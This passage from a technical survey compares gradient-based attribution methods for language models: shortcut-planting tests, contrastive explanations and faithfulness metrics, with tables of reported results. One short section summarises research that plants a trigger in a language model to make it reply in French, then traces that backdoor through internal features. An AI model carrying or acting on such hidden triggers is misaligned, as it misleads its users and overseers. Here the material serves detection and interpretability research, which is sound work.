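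No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions forward through the attention layers, scored highest on GPT-2 XL, at 89%, but reached only 61% on the larger Llama model. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking differs so much between model families, which is another reason to follow Ding and Koehn's advice.

Llama 3.2 3B is small by current standards. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses similar prompts, pairing nouns such as "key" and "cabinets", on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it alters the models' internal activations instead of scoring words. The 1,200 prompts could also be used to test gradient heatmaps on those models.

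A good result on agreement may not extend to other tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* uses gradients to score a model's internal components rather than its input words. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, gradient × input scored 1.21 and integrated gradients scored 1.25, where higher is better. On addition, gradient × input scored 0.14 and integrated gradients scored 1.20.

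## Testing gradient scores on planted shortcut words

The agreement test has to assume that the model took the verb's number from the right noun. Researchers can avoid this assumption by choosing which word a model will rely on. They add a made-up word to the training texts, set the labels according to that word, and confirm that the trained model has learned the rule. A faithful heatmap should then rank the made-up word first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers then know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from people's opinions about which words are important.

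Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed their version of the test for developers who use heatmaps to find errors in a classifier. A model can do well on its test set by learning a *shortcut*, a rule that fits the training data but probably won't hold elsewhere. Heatmaps have helped expose medical image classifiers that relied on doctors' marks in the pictures. With text, it is hard to know which heatmap to trust. In one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, and gradient × input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier favours certain names couldn't use these two heatmaps to check.

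### How to plant a shortcut

Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post about the study, illustrate the procedure with a positive film review and two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea":

1. Add both words to the classifier's vocabulary.
2. Insert both at random positions in some of the training reviews, and set the label by their order. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has "zeroa" first, so its label becomes negative. If "onea" came first, the label would be positive.
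3. Insert only one of the words in some other reviews and keep the original label. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive.
4. Train one classifier on this mixture and another of the same design on the original data.
5. Test both on new reviews that all contain the pair. The first classifier should be right nearly every time, and the second about half the time.
6. Compute a heatmap for each test review and check whether "zeroa" and "onea" have the two highest scores.

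Step 2 randomizes the order, so the rest of the review does not help predict the new label. A classifier that is right every time must be using the planted words.

This is the *ordered pair* shortcut. Bastings and colleagues also planted a *single token*, where "zeroa" or "onea" decides the label by itself, and a *token in context*, where either word decides the label only if a third special word is also present. They used three datasets: SST2, short film reviews of about 20 tokens; IMDB, reviews about ten times as long; and Toxicity, Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on each dataset. Every classifier trained on planted data labeled at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly.

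The researchers measured *precision*, the share of the planted words that appear at the top of the ranking. If a method ranks the words in the example "onea", "charming", "zeroa" and then the rest, its precision is 0.5, because only one of the shortcut's two words is in the top two. The researchers also recorded how far down the ranking a developer would have to read to find all the planted words, which is 3 in this example. Random scores had a precision of 0.10 or less.

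### What each method found

Each cell gives the precision on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order. The integrated gradients results use 100 steps and the gradient of the logit.

| Model | Score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | .99, .99, .99 | .99, .87, .99 | 1.00, .96, 1.00 |
| | Average of the gradient's entries | .41, .41, .41 | .44, .38, .45 | .42, .41, .44 |
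| | Gradient × input | .29, .59, .41 | .58, .35, .43 | .31, .50, .47 |
| | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | .29, .59, .41 | .58, .35, .43 | .31, .50, .47 |
| | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | .71, .99, .69 | .58, .62, .50 | .71, .61, .47 |
| | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | .79, .28, .36 | .27, .47, .46 | .14, .27, .18 |
| | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | .98, .99, 1.00 | .88, .77, .59 | .77, .71, .78 |
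| LSTM | Gradient norm (L2) | .95, 1.00, .37 | .50, .50, .54 | .51, .52, .56 |
| | Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | .76, .35, .68 | .92, .81, .88 |
| | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, .99, 1.00 | .72, .67, .95 | .83, .80, .95 |
| | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | .84, .66, .85 | .85, .80, .66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect, and it takes one backward pass, compared with 3,000 forward passes for LIME. Its lowest precision, 0.87, was higher than any other method's on the same task. These results are some of the best evidence for unsigned gradient scores. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of words could determine BERT's label.

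The norm did much worse on the LSTM. For two-word shortcuts its precision was close to 0.5, as it would be if the norm usually found one planted word and missed the other. The LSTM probably used both words, because LIME usually found both on the same LSTM. The accuracy check alone could not establish this. With the token in context, for example, a classifier that ignored the context word would still have passed, because every planted test text contains that word.

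Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. For the norms and gradient × input, it didn't matter whether the researchers differentiated the logit or the probability, because these classifiers have only one logit and the slope of the probability is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for every word in a text. With integrated gradients, this factor changes along the path, so the choice can affect the ranking. On BERT with the mask baseline, switching from the logit to the probability lowered precision for a single token in Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27.

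LIME's results depended on which token it used to replace hidden words. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. The researchers suspect this is because BERT continued to see unknown-word tokens, but not mask tokens, while learning the task.

### Why gradient × input failed on BERT

The rankings suggest that gradient × input usually detected the planted word on BERT but often gave it the wrong sign. For a single token in IMDB, the word ranked first in 59% of reviews, but its average position across all reviews was 106, so its average position in the other 41% must have been about (106 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 257. In the LSTM's version of this test, random scores put the word at position 120 on average, which implies reviews of roughly 240 tokens. BERT's reviews are a little longer because it splits some words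 into pieces. So when the planted word wasn't first, it was usually close to last, where a signed ranking puts large negative scores. The figures for SST2 and Toxicity show the same pattern.

Averaging the gradient's entries probably failed because BERT normalises each token's vector before its first layer, by subtracting the average of the vector's entries and dividing by their spread. Adding the same amount to every entry of the vector therefore has no effect on the output, so the gradient's entries must add up to zero. Their average is then zero for every word, apart from rounding error.

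Normalisation also brings gradient × input close to zero, as it did for the vector (3, 4) in the discussion of AttnLRP. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive how much of the total score survives a normalisation step:

total before the step = (1 − V / (ε + V)) × total after the step

Here V is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With V = 1 and ε = 0.001, about 99.9% of the total disappears. The remainder can have either sign but may still be largest for a word with a very large gradient.

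The same reasoning would explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline got exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests on BERT. The path from zero to the input only rescales the vectors, and normalisation undoes the rescaling. The gradient at each point on the path therefore differs from the gradient at the input only in length, by a factor shared by all words, so averaging these gradients gives the same ranking as using one. This holds if the researchers rescaled the whole vector that BERT normalises, including the part that encodes the token's position, and the identical figures suggest they did. A mask baseline avoids the problem because it also changes the direction of the vectors, and it did better in most of the tests.

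Ranking the words by the absolute value of gradient × input would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the sign is the main problem, precision should rise nearly as high as it is with the norm.

Bastings and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for why the norm itself did better on BERT than on the LSTM. BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, may make its gradients less noisy.

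### When the sign matters

A norm can identify a decisive word without showing which label the word supports. In "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", the score must be high for the planted words, "zeroa" and "onea", and low for all the others. "Charming" and "fun" favour the opposite label, but the classifier has learned to ignore them when the planted pair is present, so they should have little effect on the output. Restricting the test to texts where the shortcut reverses the original label gave very similar results.

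The agreement test is different because the explanation has to show which noun favours the plural, and a gradient norm can't show that. A norm also wouldn't help a developer who wanted to know whether "eastwood" made a review's label more positive or more negative.

The sign doesn't explain all the differences between the two tests, though. In the agreement test, the norm beat gradient × input on BERT but lost to it on Poerner and colleagues' small recurrent networks, the same pattern as for two-word shortcuts here. So the choice between these scores seems to depend on the architecture as well as on the question.

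Even a perfect ranking of the words by importance doesn't show the rule the classifier applies to them. A heatmap that shades "zeroa" and "onea" doesn't show that their order matters. To find that out, the developer would have to swap the two words and run the classifier again.

### Newer models

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the planted shortcut is a trigger that makes a language model respond in French. The method multiplies gradients by activations to score features inside the model rather than input words. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps to produce French text, even when it doesn't control the response to the trigger. In one model with 8 billion parameters, three features from layer 31 were among the top 20 for 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper therefore argues that researchers should check such scores by intervening on the features.

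Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted real actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the shortcut affected only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews.

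The researchers then took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the bad actor's name or a random one. A good method should give the bad actor's name clearly higher scores. Integrated gradients separated the two sets of names less well than LIME and a new method that traces the output of certain attention heads back to words. Eshuijs and colleagues used the absolute values of all scores, so the scores' signs can't explain the difference. Unfortunately, they didn't test the gradient norm on their shortcut, which is weaker and more natural than "zeroa".

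*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested the norm on larger models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In this test, the method should identify an example in the prompt rather than a single word. A prompt may show that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only one example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to a new input, and a good method should give the decisive example one of the two highest scores.

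The gradient norm was the best gradient method on most of the six tasks, and integrated gradients was the worst on all of them. This agrees with the BERT results. However, gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, and every method did poorly on three of the tasks.

The words that the answer key marks as important may also not be the ones the model uses. When the researchers removed the decisive example from one task, Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly 98% of the time if the rule was to copy the letter in a certain position, but only 0.5% of the time if the rule was to copy the odd one out. The model evidently used the first rule by default. When that rule is correct, the model may not need the decisive example, so a heatmap that gives the example a low score could be faithful.

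### From planted words to natural shortcuts

Planted nonsense words are an unusually easy target. The classifier relies on them completely, whereas natural clues are usually weaker and the rest of the text also affects the prediction. Their embeddings may also be unusual, because BERT wasn't trained on these words before it learned the task. Because the model normalises a token's input vector, halving the whole vector doubles its gradient without changing the prediction, so a new word could get a high gradient norm partly because its embedding is small. A simple control would be to compute heatmaps for texts like "a charming and zeroa fun movie", where "zeroa" shouldn't affect the label. If the norm still ranked "zeroa" first, the near-perfect precision would be less impressive. Comparing a planted name with a random name, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

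Natural shortcuts may not be single words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for them in BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, after training both to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. A language model proposed patterns and then edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. Nine of the ten patterns affected BERT's predictions, and six affected RoBERTa's. One of the main patterns was that the two sentences shared words. A heatmap might shade some of the shared words, but it couldn't show that they mattered because they appeared in both sentences. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the planted test for shortcuts of this kind rather than assuming the results carry over.

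These edits also show why a word's correlation with a label doesn't provide a known answer. Training examples containing "never" had 2.86 times the odds of being contradictions, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the word. On sentiment data, none of the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava found affected the classifier.

Ratings in film reviews are closer to the planted words. According to Filippova and Ebert, "7 out of 10" can be enough for a positive prediction even when someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) measured how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five top-scoring tokens in 100 reviews that contain ratings. Methods that also used training examples generally found the ratings more often than ordinary heatmaps did. But the gradient heatmaps in that study averaged the gradient's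 entries, the same setting that failed on BERT, so the comparison provides little evidence about scores based on the gradient's norm.

Researchers have also used gradient scores to remove shortcuts. *DBR* (2025) takes the L2 norm of each word's integrated gradients vector and treats the highest-scoring words as shortcuts. This seems risky because a high score doesn't distinguish a shortcut from good evidence. A sentiment classifier, for example, should rely heavily on words like "dreadful".

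In practice, developers also don't know which word to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data and found the explanation methods they tested ineffective when the user is assumed not to know what the shortcut is. Filippova and Ebert suggest combining scores from many texts to make patterns easier to spot. A word like "zeroa" would stand out quickly in the combined scores, but an actor's name that appears in 0.3% of reviews could be much harder to notice.

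## Explaining why a model chose one word rather than another

Unlike a classifier with a few labels, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, and each choice involves grammar, meaning and style at once. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that ordinary saliency scores mix the evidence for all of these. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word of the prompt, here "from". This word helps explain the "-ing" form, but it fits "crying" and "walking" equally well, so it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking".

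Their remedy is to explain why the model predicted one word, the *target*, instead of a named alternative, the *foil*. If the target is "barking", the word that favours it over "crying" is "dog", and the word that favours it over "walking" is "stop". The idea comes from research on how people explain events. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), people often understand "why P?" as "why P rather than Q?", and if nobody states Q, the reader may assume a Q that the explanation doesn't fit.

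### Subtracting the foil's logit

Take one context word with embedding e, and let zₜ and z_f be the logits of the target and the foil. The contrastive gradient is the gradient of the difference between them:

g* = gradient of (zₜ − z_f) = gradient of zₜ − gradient of z_f

If the context word affects both logits in the same way, the two gradients cancel. Yin and Neubig turn g* into a score per word in the usual ways, and they also adapt occlusion, which they call erasure:

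- contrastive gradient norm = sum of the absolute values in g*
- contrastive gradient × input = g* · e
- contrastive erasure = (fall in zₜ after erasing the word) − (fall in z_f after erasing the word)

In this invented example, the ordinary scores rank "from" first and the contrastive scores rank "dog" first.

| | "from" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Gradient of the logit of "barking" | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
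| Gradient of the logit of "crying" | (2.5, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Contrastive gradient | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5) |
| L1 norm, "barking" alone | 4 | 2 |
| L1 norm, contrastive | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input, "barking" alone | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 0.5 | 2 |

For the gradient norm, the subtraction has to come before taking the norm. The L1 norms for "crying" alone are 3.5 and 1.5, so subtracting them from the norms for "barking" would give 0.5 for both context words and hide the role of "dog". For gradient × input, the order doesn't matter. For erasure, if removing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" by 4 and that of "crying" by 3.6, the contrastive score is only 0.4.

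Swapping the target and the foil reverses the sign of contrastive gradient × input but leaves the contrastive gradient norm unchanged, so the norm can't show whether "dog" pushes the model toward the target or the foil.

### Agreement with grammatical evidence

To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one is grammatical and the other is not. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" becomes ungrammatical if the last word is changed to "herself", and the evidence for the right choice is "teenagers". They took 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and wrote rules to find this evidence automatically. They then checked how highly each method ranked the evidence when explaining GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion.

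The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence counts as 1 if the evidence comes first in the ranking, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random scores got 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo.

| Score | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
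| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did better every time, but most of the gains are small, and the contrastive gradient scores barely beat random ones on GPT-Neo. The averages also conceal a strong effect of distance. These are the results for gradient × input on GPT-2 in four of the sets:

| Agreement between | Average distance in words | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
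|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this mouse") | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective between them ("those lucky guys") | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Name and pronoun ("Katherine can't help herself") | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Subject and verb, with another noun between them ("a sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Ordinary gradient × input seems to have picked the last word almost regardless of the question. Its score was nearly perfect when the last word was the evidence and worse than chance otherwise. The contrast lowered the result in four of the 11 sets listed in the paper's appendix, and in all four the evidence usually came directly before the target.

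The fall from 0.98 to 0.51 is still a failure of the contrastive score. The word "this" distinguishes "mouse" from "mice", so a good contrastive score should have kept it at the top.

On GPT-Neo, however, ordinary gradient × input didn't favour the last word, scoring only 0.42 on pairs like "this mouse", and the contrast improved results on just three of the 11 sets. So whether gradient × input favours the last word, and how much the contrast helps, depend on the model.

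When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive scores had no clear advantage, perhaps because the grammatical evidence did not influence those predictions much. Like the earlier agreement tests, this one measures plausibility.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the test on several sizes of GPT-2 and on two other model families, OPT and BLOOM. The contrastive gradient and erasure scores matched the evidence less well than ALTI-Logit, which did best on GPT-2 XL in the agreement tests. In one sentence where GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have", the contrastive gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure all failed to pick out the subject, "report", and disagreed with one another.

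### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also studied whether the scores help people predict what GPT-2 will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence, two candidates for the next word and, except in a control condition, a heatmap. They guessed which candidate GPT-2 favoured and reported whether the heatmap was useful. The candidates came from 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "is" and "are" or "wine" and "grape". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so a student couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

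Yin and Neubig left out the gradient norm because it has no sign. In the preprint, they add that it also matched the grammatical evidence less well than the other scores.

| Heatmap | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
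| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 correct guesses in 800. After adjustment for differences between students and word pairs, the p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. It is also unclear where the gain came from. In the raw percentages, it came mostly from sentences GPT-2 got wrong, but in the adjusted analysis, there was an improvement only for sentences the model got right.

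For erasure, adding the contrast raised by 18 points the share of heatmaps that students found useful, far more than it raised their accuracy. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer would most want an explanation, students did only slightly better than chance even with the contrastive heatmaps. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to user studies applies here too.

### Grouping foils by their evidence

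The third evaluation had no known correct answers. Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each of eight parts of speech as targets and paired each with 10,000 foils in 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each target and foil, they joined the scores from all 500 sentences into one list. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group foils with similar lists. GPT-2 should use similar context words to rule out foils in the same group.

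Many groups of foils made linguistic sense. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and capitalised forms. For "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "boxes". For "black", one group contained colours and another contained nationalities and regions. Other groups are harder to interpret because they contain mostly frequent words such as "the", "to" and "a".

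The groups also suggested which context words GPT-2 relied on. "Relativity" favoured "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes, and "dating" and "traced" favoured "back" over other adverbs. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of that gender earlier in the text had often made that choice more likely.

Some of this structure follows from how the model computes logits. A word's logit is the dot product of the model's final hidden vector and the word's output vector. In a given context, the foil therefore affects the contrastive gradient only through its output vector, so two foils with nearly identical output vectors must get nearly identical heatmaps. Yin and Neubig partly address this by listing each foil's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. These neighbours often differ from the other foils in its group. The neighbours of "she", for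 example, include "he", "they" and "we". So the groups seem to contain information that isn't obvious from the embeddings alone.

The experiment required 800 million explanations and about 48 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers left out erasure because they considered it too slow, but it should have been faster here. Each forward run produces logits for the whole vocabulary, so for a 30-word context, 31 runs would give contrastive erasure scores for all 10,000 foils. The gradient methods normally need a separate backward pass for each foil.

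### Choosing the foil

For a single foil, the contrastive gradient takes about as much computation as the ordinary one. Choosing the foil is harder, because "dog" and "stop" can each correctly explain "barking", depending on the foil. Some tasks supply one, such as the other form of a verb. In their study of rule learning, Ye and colleagues used the answer that the wrong rule would give. They used this foil for erasure, the gradient norm and gradient × input, but not for integrated gradients, which may have contributed to that method's poor results.

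With few possible outputs, the contrast may make little difference. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and contrastive scores on text classifiers. For sentiment, the two had a correlation above 0.99, probably because explaining "positive" already means explaining it against "negative". For short biographies with five possible medical occupations, both kinds of score agreed about equally well with the words people had marked as evidence. However, people marked an average of four words when asked to explain why the answer was one occupation rather than another, compared with eight when asked to explain the occupation alone.

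A user who doesn't want to name a foil can differentiate the log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The loss-gradient formula in the PRU comparison shows that the resulting gradient is an average of the contrastive gradients for all possible foils, weighted by their probability. If nearly all the likely alternatives to "barking" also end in "-ing", most of the effect of "from" should cancel. But the average mixes the reasons for rejecting "crying" with those for rejecting "walking".

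Explaining a word's log-probability can give different results from explaining its logit. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) computed integrated gradients for both on 120 factual questions, using a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The two rankings of prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.57.

### Why the difference should be in logits

Subtracting probabilities can remove most of the contrast. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, and a researcher masks one of two parts of the input:

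| Masked part | Target's probability afterwards | Foil's probability afterwards | Fall in target | Fall in target minus fall in foil | Fall in target's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.302 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.054 |

Part A makes the target more likely relative to the vocabulary in general, while part B does much more to make the foil less likely. The difference in probabilities ranks A first because the foil's probability is too small to affect the difference much. The last column divides the target's probability by the sum of the two probabilities and ranks B first. That share depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the contrastive logit score also avoids the problem.

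Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found this effect in a model that translates English speech into French text. To find which parts of the audio made the model choose a feminine or masculine form for words describing the speaker, they masked parts of the recording instead of computing gradients. Maps based on the difference in probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the share.

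The share did better than the probability difference in deletion tests. When the researchers removed the 2% of the audio that the probability difference ranked highest, the model produced either form of the word less than 20% of the time, so those regions mattered for producing the word at all. When they removed the 20% that the share ranked highest, the model still produced one of the two forms more than 30% of the time. Removing only the top 5% by share switched feminine forms to masculine in over 70% of the cases where the model still produced either form.

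Masculine forms were harder to switch, and the rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case there would be no particular sound to remove. A heatmap of the input can't show such a default, as was also true of the transformer's preference for "he" on Winobias. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applies Conti and colleagues' method to more languages and models and reports that masking up to 20% of the audio features flips the gender in 37% to 47% of examples.

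### Weaknesses that subtraction leaves in place

Saturation still affects contrastive gradients, because the difference between two zero gradients is zero. Gradient × input still extrapolates to a zero embedding, and normalisation can cancel most of its total. Neither score can show that "stop" and "dog" matter only in combination.

Subtraction can also make noise more prominent. If the gradients of the two logits share a large component but each also has small, unrelated fluctuations, the shared component cancels and the fluctuations remain. This may be one reason why contrastive gradient × input failed to highlight "this" in "this mouse", though nobody appears to have tested that explanation. Contrastive erasure doesn't depend on gradients, but it still gives the model an unnatural input.

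Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to test contrastive scores without unnatural inputs. They masked the highest-scoring words and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text that favoured the foil. If the scores are faithful, masking fewer words should be enough to flip the first model's answer. On film reviews, with a version of Gemma-2b trained for the task, flipping the answer required masking 32% to 35% of the words when they were ranked by the contrastive gradient norm, and 44% to 46% when they were ranked at random. With the instruction-following version, the figures were 40% to 42% for the norm and about 45% for random ranking. On news topics, no method consistently beat random ranking for the instruction-following version.

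### Explaining mistakes by current models

Contrastive scores are well suited to explaining mistakes because the correct word can serve as the foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied this approach to Qwen3 models' failures on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and tool use. They identified the first wrong token in each answer and explained the difference between its logit and that of a better token, mainly with AttnLRP.

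In one case, the user asked Qwen3-0.6B for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the plain gradient gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP highlighted the instruction, including "not allowed" and "commas". Across 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first, which took an average of 3.7 tokens with the plain gradient and 1.7 with AttnLRP. The test doesn't require the model to switch to the right token, so some of the masking may just have disrupted the prediction. Even so, the gap suggests that a well-chosen foil doesn't make up for a poor gradient score.

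Tan and colleagues often could not find a foil. They required a token that, when substituted, would lead the model to a correct answer. They searched the model's ten most likely tokens, then those of a larger model, and finally looked for one by hand. They found no suitable token for about two thirds of the failures in instruction following and tool use, and for more than a third of those in mathematics and coding. After other exclusions, they could analyse only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test. Many mistakes develop over a whole passage, so changing a single word would not have prevented them.

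When several foils were available, the choice among them had a limited effect. The researchers tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

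## Testing gradient scores on large language models that generate text

A mistake in a long answer often develops over a whole passage, so explaining a single word may not be enough. A decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next:

log p(response) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

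If a 100-token prompt leads to a 200-token answer, there are 200 predictions to explain. The first depends on 100 tokens and the last on 299, of which the model wrote 199. A complete set of scores fills 39,900 cells of a table with one row per generated token and one column per earlier token. A heatmap for the last token alone may mostly highlight the model's own previous sentence rather than the prompt.

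One backward pass can cover the whole response, because the gradient of the total log-probability is the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens. But the gradient can't pass through the choice of a token. If the model wrote "12" in the middle of a calculation, the derivative holds "12" fixed and leaves out the possibility that a different prompt would have led the model to write "15" and then a different answer.

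### How much text a test keeps

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights can all explain the next token of a large model, and researchers usually compare them by removing words. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two such tests that use the scores themselves rather than only their order. Every score has to lie between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency test, Soft-NS, each token stays with a probability equal to its score, and the researcher sets the other embeddings to zero. In the comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC, each token *disappears* with a probability equal to its score. If D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and D₀ is that distance when every embedding is zero, then

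Soft-NS = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

Soft-NC = D / D₀

Higher is better in both tests. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Grad-ELLM* that the scores also determine how much text is kept. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps most of the text, so the prediction hardly changes and the method looks faithful.

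Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose four tokens score 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. Without the correction, the test would keep an average of 1.34 tokens. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the test keeps an average of 2, and the order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

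The table compares the two versions of the sufficiency test on film reviews, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Value zeroing sets a token's contribution to attention to zero and measures how much the model's internal vectors change.

| Method | Tokens kept in the original test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
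| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second in the original test, which is a good reason to distrust that test. After the correction, they rank last, while attention and value zeroing move from the bottom to the top. Integrated gradients falls from third to fourth, and the plain gradient ranks just above random. Attention and value zeroing also rank highest in the corrected test with Mistral 7B on the same reviews.

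The argument fits the original comprehensiveness test less well. That test removed about 80 tokens with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients, yet both got 0.005. Grad-ELLM got 0.013, so the number of tokens removed can't fully explain its lead.

Over all five datasets, which also include yes-or-no questions, questions about stories and biographies, the corrected averages are much closer together:

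| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

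On sufficiency, plain gradients do slightly better than attention on both models. On comprehensiveness, they do much better on Llama but slightly worse than random on Mistral. Integrated gradients used only 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 its inventors found necessary, so it may be able to do better. Huang and Chan observe that most methods beat random scores only when more than half the tokens remain.

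### Combining gradients with attention

Grad-ELLM, their own method, starts from the way an attention layer builds its output. For the position that predicts the next token, the output is a sum of value vectors vᵢ, one per earlier token, multiplied by attention weights λᵢ. Let w be the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to that output. Then

score of token *i* = max(0, λᵢ × (w · vᵢ))

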